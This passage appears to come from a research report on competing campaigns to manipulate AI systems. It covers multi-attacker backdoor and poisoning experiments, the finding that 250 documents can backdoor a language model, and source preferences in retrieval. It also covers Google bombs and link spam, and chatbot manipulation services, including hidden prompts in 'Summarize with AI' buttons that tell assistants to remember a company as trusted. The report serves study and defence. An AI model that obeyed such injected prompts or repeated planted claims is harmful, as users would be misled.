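Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) was an early study of how models settle disagreements between documents. It used 2,208 web paragraphs that answered yes or no to 238 disputed questions. Models of the time, such as Llama 2, relied heavily on how relevant a paragraph was to the question. They mostly ignored scientific references, a neutral tone and other things that people look for.

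Newer models give some weight to the source of a claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on contradictory claims about invented people, places and products, so that no model could know the answer from training. The models generally favored claims from governments most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences would help a government compete with a lone blogger but can't settle a dispute between two governments.

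Repetition overrode these preferences. When a claim from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over a government source that appeared once. The repetition shifted the models' answers by an average of 30 percentage points, or 34 when the second copy was attributed to a different user. When Schuster and colleagues named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded to the number of copies rather than the number of sources, which favors whoever can publish the most.

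This seems to conflict with the poor results of near-identical copies in Lee and Kim's test, but Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two answers, while Lee and Kim's models could decline to answer or say something else. Copies are also easy to remove. A simple filter for overlapping words caught all of Lee and Kim's near-identical groups and none of the varied ones. An actor can easily vary the wording with a language model, so the filter may not be much of an obstacle.

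*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repetition still changed some decisions after models had read balanced evidence, but fewer than when they had started with only their own prior belief. A rival's pages may therefore protect an answer from heavy repetition, even if neither side is trying to help the user.

Balanced evidence doesn't reliably lead a model to answer that a question is unsettled. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even with two contradictory claims and no sources. The larger models gave it a higher probability, with Qwen2.5-32B at 59%. Two equally strong campaigns might therefore lead one chatbot to answer that the question is unsettled and another to give a confident, arbitrary answer.

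The order of the documents can break such a tie. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and all relied disproportionately on whichever piece of evidence came first, regardless of its content. Shuffling the evidence didn't remove the bias. So an actor that ranks first could benefit twice, by getting into the context and by being read first. Commercial systems may differ, since Chen and Koudas found no such effect in Gemini's model.

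In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), a test with artificial data, models followed more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. If chatbots do the same with web pages, rivals have a reason to keep republishing the same claims with new dates, which would cost all of them money without adding information.

The number of documents supporting each answer also affects how well models handle questions with more than one correct answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a set of 500 ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born, which has different answers for the basketball player and the professor. Each correct answer had one to three supporting documents, and up to two other documents contained misinformation. With existing methods, Llama 3.3 70B got at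 most 32.6% of the questions fully right, and performance fell as the support became more uneven.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the advantage of planting more documents by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate. This raised accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on another test of resistance to misinformation. But if most of the documents came from one actor, most of the copies would still be arguing from that actor's documents.

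## Experiments with several attackers on one training set

The attackers in PoisonArena competed for a few places in a model's context. Training data has no such limit, because a developer can train on every document that passes its filters. Rival attackers can still interfere with each other, since a single set of weights has to fit all their examples. Most experiments on this use classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels, rather than chatbots.

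### Backdoors that interfere with each other

In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on data from several contributors. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos), which each have 60,000 images and ten labels. The defender supplied 40% of the data, and the attackers supplied the rest in equal parts. Each attacker added its own random pattern of pixels, the trigger, to 20% of its images and gave those images a label of its choice. An attack succeeded when the trained model gave that label to a new image with the same trigger.

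| Attackers | Average success, MNIST | Average success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary images, MNIST | Accuracy on ordinary images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 96% | 93% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 90% | 89% |
| 5 | 16% | 22% | 88% | 89% |
| 10 | 9% | 13% | 72% | 79% |
| 100 | 5% | 9% | 68% | 75% |

Datta and colleagues call this "backfiring" and describe the decline as linear, but most of it happens early. Adding a second attacker halves the success rate, and with ten attackers the rate is about the same as random guessing among ten labels.

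Part of the decline may be due to each attacker poisoning fewer images, rather than to rivalry. The attackers always split 60% of the data among themselves, so each had a smaller share as their number grew. With 100 attackers, each poisoned only about 60 or 70 images and might have failed even without rivals. A shortage of poisoned images is a less likely explanation when there were two attackers, since each poisoned around 3,000.

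Raising the poison rate helped an attacker only when the others didn't raise theirs. When one of five attackers went from 20% to 40%, its success rate rose from 13% to 98% on MNIST and from 10% to 53% on CIFAR-10. But when all five raised their rates to 90%, their average success rate fell from 11% to 3% on MNIST and from 13% to 8% on CIFAR-10. Datta and colleagues compare this to mutually assured destruction. The result also resembles the sellers' prisoner's dilemma, although the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker would do worse by keeping its rate low after the others had raised theirs. The poison rate also controlled how much of each image the trigger covered. At 90%, the triggers hid most of the picture, which may explain some of the drop.

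The proposed mechanism is dilution. During training, a classifier learns which features predict each label. A lone attacker's trigger is an excellent clue because it almost always appears with the same label. When several attackers target that label, the model associates it with many odd patterns, and each trigger becomes a smaller part of what the model looks for. Attackers who choose different labels also give the model conflicting lessons about what odd patterns mean. Two attackers on MNIST averaged 49% success when they chose the same label and 30% when they chose different ones, so conflicting labels made things worse but weren't the whole problem. (The exact figures are rough. Four attackers with the same label on CIFAR-10 averaged 13% in one test and 48% in another with apparently identical settings.)

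A defender can exploit this by adding fake attackers. Datta and colleagues added triggers to some of the defender's images but kept the correct labels, which trained the model to give such patterns little weight. A lone attacker's success rate on MNIST fell from 96% to 2%. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 96% to 83%, which is a large loss for a model that may not be under attack.

### Failed attacks and wrong answers

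Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, repeated the experiment on four image datasets. A lone attacker succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. With 100 attackers, the average success rate was 28% on MNIST and about 12% on the other three datasets. The attackers had ruined each other's attacks, but the model still labeled only 10% to 16% of the triggered images correctly, little better than guessing. Failed attacks on retrieval can similarly reduce accuracy. Unlike in the earlier experiment, accuracy on ordinary images held up in three of the four datasets.

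Datta and Shadbolt suggest that a model has room for only a few backdoors, and that training adds one only if doing so reduces the total error on everyone's data. Their own results cast doubt on the first claim. They tested models from about 16,000 to 129 million parameters, and five attackers were enough to push the attackers' average success rate below 40% in all of them. If lack of room were the main problem, the larger models should have held more backdoors.

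Attackers did much better when they agreed on a label. Five attackers averaged 7% success with five different labels and 94% with the same one. With 100 attackers, agreeing on a label raised the average from 20% to almost 100%. The triggers overlapped because each covered much of the image, so the model could treat them as versions of one signal. When Datta and Shadbolt made the triggers as different as possible, five attackers with the same label averaged only 15%, and the model labeled nearly 60% of the triggered images correctly. Attackers therefore seem to need similar triggers as well as a shared label. Similarity may also make them easier to stop, since a standard defense cut their average success from 94% to 27%.

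### Ten backdoors in one model

Planted behaviors don't always interfere with each other. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) planted backdoors in a model that checks whether two photos show the same person. Each backdoor made the model fail to match photos of one celebrity. When tested alone, ten such backdoors each succeeded between 97.0% and 98.3% of the time. With all ten in the same model, no backdoor's success rate fell by more than about one percentage point, and accuracy on other people barely changed.

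This model turns each photo into a list of 512 numbers, and photos of the same person get similar lists. Each edit by Zehavi and colleagues changed the model's last layer so that it mishandled the numbers typical of one person. Different people's photos produce different numbers, so the ten edits were presumably unlikely to interfere with one another. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every attacker could put its trigger on any image, and the model had to learn during training what each trigger meant.

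The attackers also had different kinds of access. Zehavi and colleagues changed the weights directly, without further training, whereas poisoned data changes them only through training, which adjusts them to fit the whole dataset. Zehavi and colleagues expect backdoors from separate rounds of poisoning to erase each other, because a model tends to forget old behavior when it trains on new data. Their experiment shows that one model can hold many planted behaviors, but not that an influence actor could plant them by publishing pages.

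### When planted signals collide

A similar question comes up in research on *algorithmic collective action*, in which users coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) tested two such groups on DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to sort résumés by occupation. Members of each group inserted a particular character throughout their résumés and labeled them with the occupation the group wanted. Each group could succeed nearly 100% of the time alone, but success fell to about 25% in some tests with both groups.

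The result depended on whether the groups' signals were distinct to the model. With one pair of characters, groups that wanted different occupations did not hurt each other, and helped each other when few people took part. With another pair, they interfered badly because the tokenizer, which splits text into units before the model processes it, had turned both characters into the same unit. The model therefore received one signal with two labels, and one group needed almost twice as many members as the other to succeed. Neither group could have found the problem by reading the résumés. When the groups wanted the same occupation, using different characters barely reduced their success.

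Rivals can also interfere with each other when they have different targets. Karan and colleagues simulated groups that changed their ratings in a film recommendation system. Two groups promoting different sets of films helped each other, but a group promoting some films and a group demoting others made each other less effective.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, turned this into a formula for classifiers. In simplified form, a group is guaranteed to succeed with a planted signal if

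own support − rivals' opposition − ordinary data's opposition > safety margin

A group's support is its share of the training data times the fraction of that share it devotes to the signal. A rival's opposition is the rival's share times how much more often it pairs the signal with another label than with the group's label. Opposition is negative if the rival pairs the signal with the same label, and zero if it uses a different signal.

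Suppose four equal groups together supply 20% of the data, all of it carrying their signals, and that overcoming the ordinary data, with the safety margin, takes 8%. If all four attach the same label to the same signal, they act as one group with 20% and succeed. If each uses its own signal, each has only 5%, which isn't enough. If they attach four different labels to the same signal, the formula doesn't guarantee success for any of them, even if they supply much more data.

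The formula adds up all the rivals' opposition even when the rivals disagree with each other, so it sometimes fails to guarantee a success that would happen. For example, if one group has 8% of the data and three rivals have 4% each, the formula counts 12% against the first group. But if each rival wants a different label, the first group's label is still the most common one for that signal, and a classifier would normally choose it. This would give a large actor an advantage over several small ones that can't agree.

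Battiloro and colleagues also trained 120 classifiers on synthetic and US census data that two groups had altered. In 118 of them, the groups did at least as well as the formula guaranteed. In 17 of the 60 set-ups, though, the formula didn't guarantee any success.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Battiloro and colleagues also compare planting an association with removing one. A group can plant an association using a rare signal that hardly appears in ordinary data, so little of that data counteracts it. To remove an existing association, the group must overcome all the ordinary data that supports it. This difference may explain why small amounts of poisoned data work so well against language models.

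Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for these models would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

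One person could write 250 documents, so a big budget gives little advantage in planting a rare association. Larger training sets also give attackers more places to plant documents. But the backdoor may not last. When the researchers trained another model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

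A backdoor is also of limited use to most influence actors, because it works only when users include the trigger in their questions. An invented name, such as that of the supposed Danish pilot Jepp Hansen, is like a rare trigger that users might type on their own. A small firm might benefit in the same way by being the first to describe a new product. It is unknown whether about 250 documents could teach a model a false claim of this kind, since the experiments tested only gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests.

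### Contested beliefs

In the 250-document experiment, almost no documents except the planted ones contained the trigger, regardless of the training set's size. The result therefore doesn't show that the number of planted documents matters more than their share when other people write about the same subject. If share matters more, 250 new pages about Crimea would achieve little, because they would add only about 0.1% to the 220,050 Russian and Ukrainian state media articles that Li and colleagues compared, and independent pages would reduce their share further.

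No published study appears to have tested rival campaigns against each other in a language model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from web text. A direct test would involve training copies of one model on documents that make two incompatible claims, varying the ratio of documents for each claim and the total number of documents, and then asking the models ordinary questions with no trigger.

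Competing attacks could affect a language model quite differently from a classifier. A classifier picks one label, so a small majority of the examples can decide every answer, as in an all-pay auction. Training a language model to predict text rewards it for learning how often each claim appears. If 60% of the relevant text supports one claim, the model might repeat that claim in about 60% of its answers, as in a Tullock contest with r = 1. It might also learn the contexts in which each claim usually appears. Russia and Ukraine could then both succeed, with the model giving Russia's answer in Russian and Ukraine's in Ukrainian. Later training could override either pattern, for example by teaching the model to describe the dispute neutrally.

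### Removing one side's pages

Developers can also intervene before training starts. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the data for a 30-billion-parameter model that supports 34 European languages. For every language, Tilde first removed pages from blacklisted websites, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. It treats compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

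The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they added a Russian-only filter. A program sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic, and the developers removed the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Tilde knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered propaganda in this way.

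The second filter removed pages by topic rather than by viewpoint, so it would remove a Russian critic's essay about the war along with a state outlet's report. The model would then learn about the war mainly from text in other languages, where Tilde argues that writers can express a range of views. This probably weakens the Russian government's influence overall. But if any Russian-language propaganda got through, there would be few pages in Russian to counter it, much as in a data void. Tilde acknowledges that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda and that strict filtering may have removed useful material, such as forum discussions. Tilde didn't test the model for political bias, so the filters' effect on the model's answers is unknown.

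Filtering is probably more useful against attempts to shift contested beliefs than against backdoors. If a crawl contained all 3.6 million articles that the Pravda network reportedly published in 2024, a filter that caught 99% of them would still let 36,000 through, far more than the 250 documents needed for a backdoor. But on a question that many other pages discuss, removing 99% of one side's material could easily change which side has more. The filter would also need to catch copies on other websites, which a list of the network's own addresses would miss.

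## The record of web search

Shops, activists and pranksters have been trying to change Google's rankings since the late 1990s, and Google has repeatedly changed its rules in response. Nobody designed this contest, and it has lasted much longer than the experiments described so far, in which researchers decided who took part and how the platform behaved.

### Links as votes

Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so a site owner could move up by repeating a keyword. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a different approach in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). They treated a link from one page to another as a vote. A page's score, called PageRank, is

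PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T_1)/C(T_1) + … + PR(T_n)/C(T_n)]

Here T_1 to T_n are the pages that link to page A, C is the number of links on each, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and for less if that page links to many others. Google also used the *anchor text*, the clickable words in a link, as a clue to what the linked page was about.

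Votes were easy to fake. A page that nobody links to still has a score of 0.15. A shop owner who creates 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to the shop, adds 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 127.5, to the shop's score. A genuine page with ten links on it would need a score of 1,500 to add as much. A group of pages that exist mainly to link to other pages and raise their rank is called a *link farm*.

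### A Google bomb with two sides

Anchor text also made *Google bombs* possible. If enough people use the same words to link to a page, the page can rank first for those words even if it doesn't contain them.

In September 2003, Democratic presidential candidate Dick Gephardt called George W. Bush a "miserable failure". The next month, liberal blogger George Johnston started a campaign to link that phrase to Bush's official biography. The biography became Google's top result for the phrase within six weeks, according to *Engineering Google Results to Make a Political Point* (McNichol, 2004). Some members of a conservative forum thought Google itself was biased and suggested a boycott. After others explained how the campaign worked, members backed a counter-campaign to link the phrase to the filmmaker Michael Moore. Other counter-campaigns targeted Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton.

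The Mail & Guardian's *Bush bombs ‘miserable failure’ in cyberspace battle* (2004) reported that Carter and Moore were in second and third place by 23 January 2004. Around the end of the month, Search Engine Journal found Moore's site in first place. But Bush was back in first place in 2005. Search Engine Watch reported that Google responded that year to complaints that the result reflected political bias.

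The search results never went back to what they would have been without the two campaigns. The clearest loser was Gephardt's own site, which explained where the phrase "miserable failure" came from and took no part in either campaign. It fell from third to seventh in three weeks as the bombers' targets moved up, according to ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure*.

The campaigns needed few people. *Deconstructing Google bombs* (Tatum, 2005) examined about 1,000 sites that linked to Bush's biography. Government sites made up 43% of them, and blogs and personal pages, most of which were taking part in the bomb, made up another 43%. McNichol reports that some bombs may have needed only 20 links. Google's director of technology said that bombs worked only on obscure queries and wouldn't work on one like "I.B.M." A query for an insult that hardly anyone had used in a link was a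 kind of data void.

The top result for a more common word was harder to keep. In March 2004, an antisemitic site called Jew Watch was Google's top result for "Jew". The blogger Daniel Sieradski asked people to link the word to Wikipedia's article instead, and the article took first place within weeks. The links may not have been the only cause, since JTA's *Google flap shows Web challenge* reports that Jew Watch's hosting company had taken the site offline for nearly a week, which also lowered its rank. Neo-Nazi sites then started a counter-campaign of links. A year later, Jew Watch was the top result again, according to haGalil's *Holocaust-Leugnung im Internet* (2005).

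Google refused to edit Google bomb results by hand. In January 2007 it introduced an algorithm that detected many of the bombs and showed pages discussing them instead. Moulton and Carattini (2007) write in *A quick word about Googlebombs* that there were fewer than a hundred well-known bombs, and that Google acted mainly because people were mistaking the results for its own opinion.

The old links still had some effect. In January 2008, a White House page was again among Google's top results for "failure". Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, explains in *Detecting Googlebombs* that Google had re-run its detection algorithm the month before and that it had missed the word. Bloggers had created the links to mock George W. Bush, a Republican, but his Democratic successor, Barack Obama, inherited the "failure" bomb in January 2009, when the new White House website sent visitors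 looking for Bush's biography to Obama's page, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009).

### Florida and the market for links

Most link spam was commercial. On 16 November 2003, just before the Christmas shopping season, Google released an update known as Florida. Search Engine Journal reports that site owners believed the update changed how Google counted links, that many honest sites lost their rankings, and that some small retailers went out of business. Search Engine Watch (2003) called the outcry unprecedented. A Google scientist apologized for "the roller coaster", and many of the missing sites soon returned at lower positions, as the SEO firm StepForth reported. These accounts come from the SEO trade, so they are better evidence of who complained than of whether search results improved.

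In 2005 Google promoted a tag that let site owners mark links that shouldn't count toward a page's ranking. It was useful against spammers who posted links on other people's blogs, but it did little about site owners who sold links and left the tag off.

J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, benefited from thousands of links of this kind. For months it was Google's top unpaid result for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It outranked Samsonite for "Samsonite carry on luggage". David Segal of the New York Times asked an SEO expert, Doug Pierce, to find out why, and published the answer in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011). Pierce found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "evening dresses" linked to Penney's page for dresses. Many were on sites unrelated to clothes, including one about casinos.

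Google demoted Penney on 9 February 2011, after Segal presented the evidence. Within two hours, Penney fell from 1st to 71st for the Samsonite search. Its average position across 59 searches dropped from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. Penney fired its search consultants and said it hadn't authorized the links. It also said unpaid search results brought in only 7% of its website's traffic.

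Whoever paid for the links bought top positions that lasted through Christmas and then disappeared in an evening. That may still have been a good deal, because Google lifted the penalty after about 90 days, long before the next Christmas season. Google had already found links to Penney's site that broke its rules on three occasions, most recently in November 2010, and had lowered the site's rankings each time. Those milder penalties hadn't ended the scheme, and Google imposed the severe one only after a newspaper investigation.

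### Panda and Penguin

Later that February, Google released Panda, an update aimed at *content farms*, sites that publish huge numbers of cheaply produced articles on whatever people are searching for. Google said that Panda noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of US queries. Suite101, Mahalo and HubPages were among the sites that lost traffic. HubPages responded by moving each author's articles to a separate subdomain, so that weak articles would do less harm to other authors' good ones, and reported that some of the traffic came back.

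Penguin followed in April 2012 and demoted sites that had used manipulative links. Google estimated that it affected 3.1% of English queries. Many link builders switched to writing guest articles for other people's blogs, with links to their clients, until Cutts warned in 2014 that this too had become spam.

Penalizing sites for bad links also created a new way to attack a rival, which was to buy bad links that pointed to the rival's site. In October 2012, Google gave site owners a tool to disown links they didn't want. Since 2016, Penguin has generally ignored bad links instead of demoting the whole site. This protects innocent sites from sabotage, but it also weakens deterrence. A link buyer whom Penguin catches now loses the benefit of the links and the money spent on them, but usually keeps the rankings it earned honestly. (Google's staff can still impose harsher penalties by hand.)

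### A year of product reviews

Many review sites use *affiliate links*, which earn them a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. This gives the sites a reason to put more work into ranking well than into testing products. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the top 20 results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They got Google's results through Startpage, a site that passes them on. They collected results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates during that time.

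Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Google's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's. The share was 18% for a simple research engine that ranked pages only by their text, and 2.35% in a large sample of the web. The web sample includes pages of every kind, so the research engine is the fairer comparison. The higher share on commercial search engines suggests that they either attract optimized pages or favor them. Pages near the top also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average, although these features couldn't be used to predict the rank of an individual page.

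After Google's updates, spam sites often vanished and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped, but affiliate pages slowly regained ground between updates. Many of the spam sites had shut down by the end of the year, but new ones kept appearing. Some had started as seemingly genuine review sites before switching to lists of products copied from Amazon. Bevendorff and colleagues describe this as a constant struggle in which neither side wins permanently.

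The evidence for the largest effect is weak. Two updates, in late August and September 2022, together removed several spam sites, but both fell between the first and second collections. The comparison therefore relies on only one earlier measurement and can't separate the effects of the two updates. There was also no version of Google without the updates to compare with.

Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the number was still high. But vocabulary became steadily more repetitive in the results of all the search engines, so the writing may have gotten worse even as the spam decreased.

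Magazines were the most common newcomers among the 30 sites that appeared most often in Google's results. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that running a low-quality review section alongside a magazine's main content had become profitable. A magazine's reputation helps those reviews rank, an advantage that a new site with equally poor reviews lacks.

Google addressed several of these tactics in March 2024, two months after the study drew wide press attention. Its new spam policies covered mass-produced pages, expired web addresses that spammers buy for their old reputation, and outside content published on established sites to rank on their reputation. Google later said that, by its own measurement, the changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. That figure doesn't show whether the spam returned, as it had after earlier updates.

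### Fake praise and fake attacks

A business can use online reviews, unlike links, to lower a rival's rating as well as raise its own. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through it, so fake reviews were much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor. The researchers looked for hotels whose TripAdvisor reviews differed from their Expedia reviews in the way one would expect if some were fake, without trying to identify individual fakes.

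Relative to Expedia, the share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor was 1.9 percentage points higher for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometer than for isolated hotels. The gap was wider if a neighbor was independent and narrower if a neighbor belonged to an owner with several hotels. Self-praise followed the same pattern. The share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, again relative to Expedia, was 2.4 points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owners had several properties than for those with small owners.

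Among hotels with 120 reviews, the TripAdvisor average, an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next to such an independent would have about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These figures are only differences between types of hotel, so the total number of fake reviews could be much higher.

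TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than the other site's users do, which would explain some of the extra praise. A difference in taste is a less plausible reason for them to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, so the evidence for fake attacks is stronger than the evidence for fake praise.

Mayzlin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the risk of getting caught. A fake review helps one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel with the same owner, so the owner of a single hotel has less to lose. When an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

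Fake praise and fake attacks can cancel out in a hotel's average rating but still make its reviews less reliable. Suppose a hotel has 120 honest reviews averaging 3.52 stars. It adds seven fake five-star reviews, and its neighbor adds six fake reviews averaging 1.5 stars. The average only falls to 3.51, but about a tenth of the reviews are now fake. Someone who reads only a few reviews, or a chatbot that retrieves only a few, could easily get the wrong impression.

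### Who gained from the race

Decades of moves and countermoves in search don't prove that rivals spent more and more for nothing. Fortune (2024) put the SEO business at $76 billion for the previous year, but one year's figure can't show a trend. Some of that money pays for useful work, such as making good pages easier to find. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some SEO. With so many sites taking part, much of the spending probably just keeps them from falling behind, as in the experiments where every seller rewrote its page. The steadily more repetitive text doesn't suggest that this effort was improving what users read.

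Large sites had advantages, though not always because they spent more on manipulation. Google's Florida update hurt small retailers that had few other sources of customers, whereas J.C. Penney could survive three months of poor rankings. Magazines could profit from reputations they had built for other reasons. In hotel reviews, however, large owners appear to have manipulated less than small ones, so a large actor's advantage depends partly on what it stands to lose.

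Penalties seem to have deterred few actors except those with valuable names. A spammer can abandon a penalized website and start another, so the expected loss is roughly the cost of a new site. Even an actor with a valuable name is not deterred if detection is rare or the penalty is short, as Penney's repeated violations suggest. Search engines have limited manipulation mainly by repeatedly undoing its effects, which is a continuing expense.

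### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A search engine shows several results at once. When the two camps fought over "miserable failure", Gephardt's site was still visible in seventh place. A chatbot usually combines its sources into one answer, and a user may never see what it left out. Users who don't check a second source also can't provide the correction that made SEO less harmful in Berman and Katona's model. Search has been moving in the same direction. Search Engine Land's *George Bush “Miserable Failure” Google Bomb Back, This Time In Knowledge Graph* shows that Bush's name later appeared for the phrase in a prominent panel beside Google's ordinary links. But a single answer can also help users, because a chatbot that detects a campaign can explain it directly, while Google's 2007 algorithm could only link to pages that did.

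Chatbots' answers also vary more than search rankings. Penney's average position of 1.3 was stable enough for a reporter to notice and an expert to investigate. ChatGPT's citations changed greatly between identical runs in Chen and Koudas's replay. Investigators would need many runs to show that a seller had an unusual advantage, so exposure is less likely and penalties deter less. This variation also makes it harder for manipulators to learn which methods work.

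Rivals can attack each other more directly through a chatbot than through a search engine. In the PageRank formula, a link can only add to a page's score, so the usual way to push a rival down was to push other pages up. Google's Penguin update briefly made sabotage through bad links a greater threat, but Google could reduce that threat by ignoring the links. A language model processes the text of the pages it retrieves, so a claim that a rival's cameras break after a month could hurt the rival as soon as the model retrieves the page. A platform can't ignore all criticism to prevent this, because users need to know about cameras that do break. Hotel reviews are therefore a better guide to this kind of competition than links.

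Google could also reverse its ranking decisions. It restored Penney in about three months, and many of the sites that Florida had removed returned within weeks. A chatbot's developer can do much the same with retrieval by blocking a site or readmitting it. But to remove a false claim that a model learned in training, the developer has to train the model further, or filter the data and train a new one. If the developer has released the weights publicly, copies that people have already downloaded will keep the claim even after the developer corrects its own.

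## Commercial manipulation of deployed chatbots

In March 2026 the annual consumer gala of China's state broadcaster exposed firms that sell places in chatbots' answers, a trade similar to the one in links that lifted J.C. Penney's search rankings. According to CGTN, a channel of the same broadcaster, these firms generate large numbers of misleading articles and post them through many accounts, where chatbots pick them up and treat them as credible. One firm said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on almost any chatbot, though it couldn't do this for more than three competing products at once. Some firms also offered "competitor-smearing", planting false information about a rival.

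### Sellers and prices

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO providers and bought a service from one. The cheapest advertised plans ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China, and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-speaking market. Ten providers advertised client counts totaling about 2,200, although they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

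The purchase cost $14. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had put 13 posts about an invented scanning technique on five Chinese websites. An hour later, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. This single purchase, on a topic nobody else had written about, shows how cheap an attempt can be but not how often attempts succeed. Low prices also don't mean that rivals spend little in total. In the Tullock contest, rivals spent the same amount when pages were cheaper and planted more of them.

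Other companies try to influence the chatbot through its users. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with a pre-written prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, mostly by examining links in emails. All the companies were real businesses, and one, like Microsoft, sold security products. These were attempts, and Microsoft reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. A successful attempt would affect only one user's assistant, so two rivals would compete directly only if the same person had clicked both their buttons.

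Content farms are growing too. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report data from DoubleVerify, a firm that measures online advertising. Monthly ad requests from low-quality AI-written pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the year to the second quarter, the number of such sites grew more than fivefold while their total traffic quadrupled. The average site therefore had fewer visits, as would be expected if new sites were crowding each other out. However, these figures don't measure spending on GEO, because many content farms exist to earn advertising money rather than to influence which products chatbots recommend.

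### One false page

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and named himself a champion. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were soon repeating the claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that he was checking a tip that people all over the internet were already manipulating chatbots this way. The topic was a data void in which Germain had no rivals. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no search interest in it.

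The publicly reported cases are mostly successes, because a reporter whose false page did nothing would have little to write about, and a GEO firm doesn't advertise the clients it failed. These cases show that manipulation is possible, but even a large number of them can't establish how often it works. Reports of them also rarely compare the chatbot's answer with what it would have said otherwise.

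In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) counted failures as well as successes. They chose 56 topics with little reliable coverage, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" in smart offices, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. The planted page appeared in only 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation, even though it had hardly any competition.

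Where the page was hosted made the biggest difference. Pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that they left for search engines to discover never appeared. This may be why Germain succeeded with an existing website. The old site's advantage depended on the chatbot. Gemini used pages from the old site in 78% of answers and from the submitted new sites in 14%, while ChatGPT used the two at similar rates (38% and 43%).

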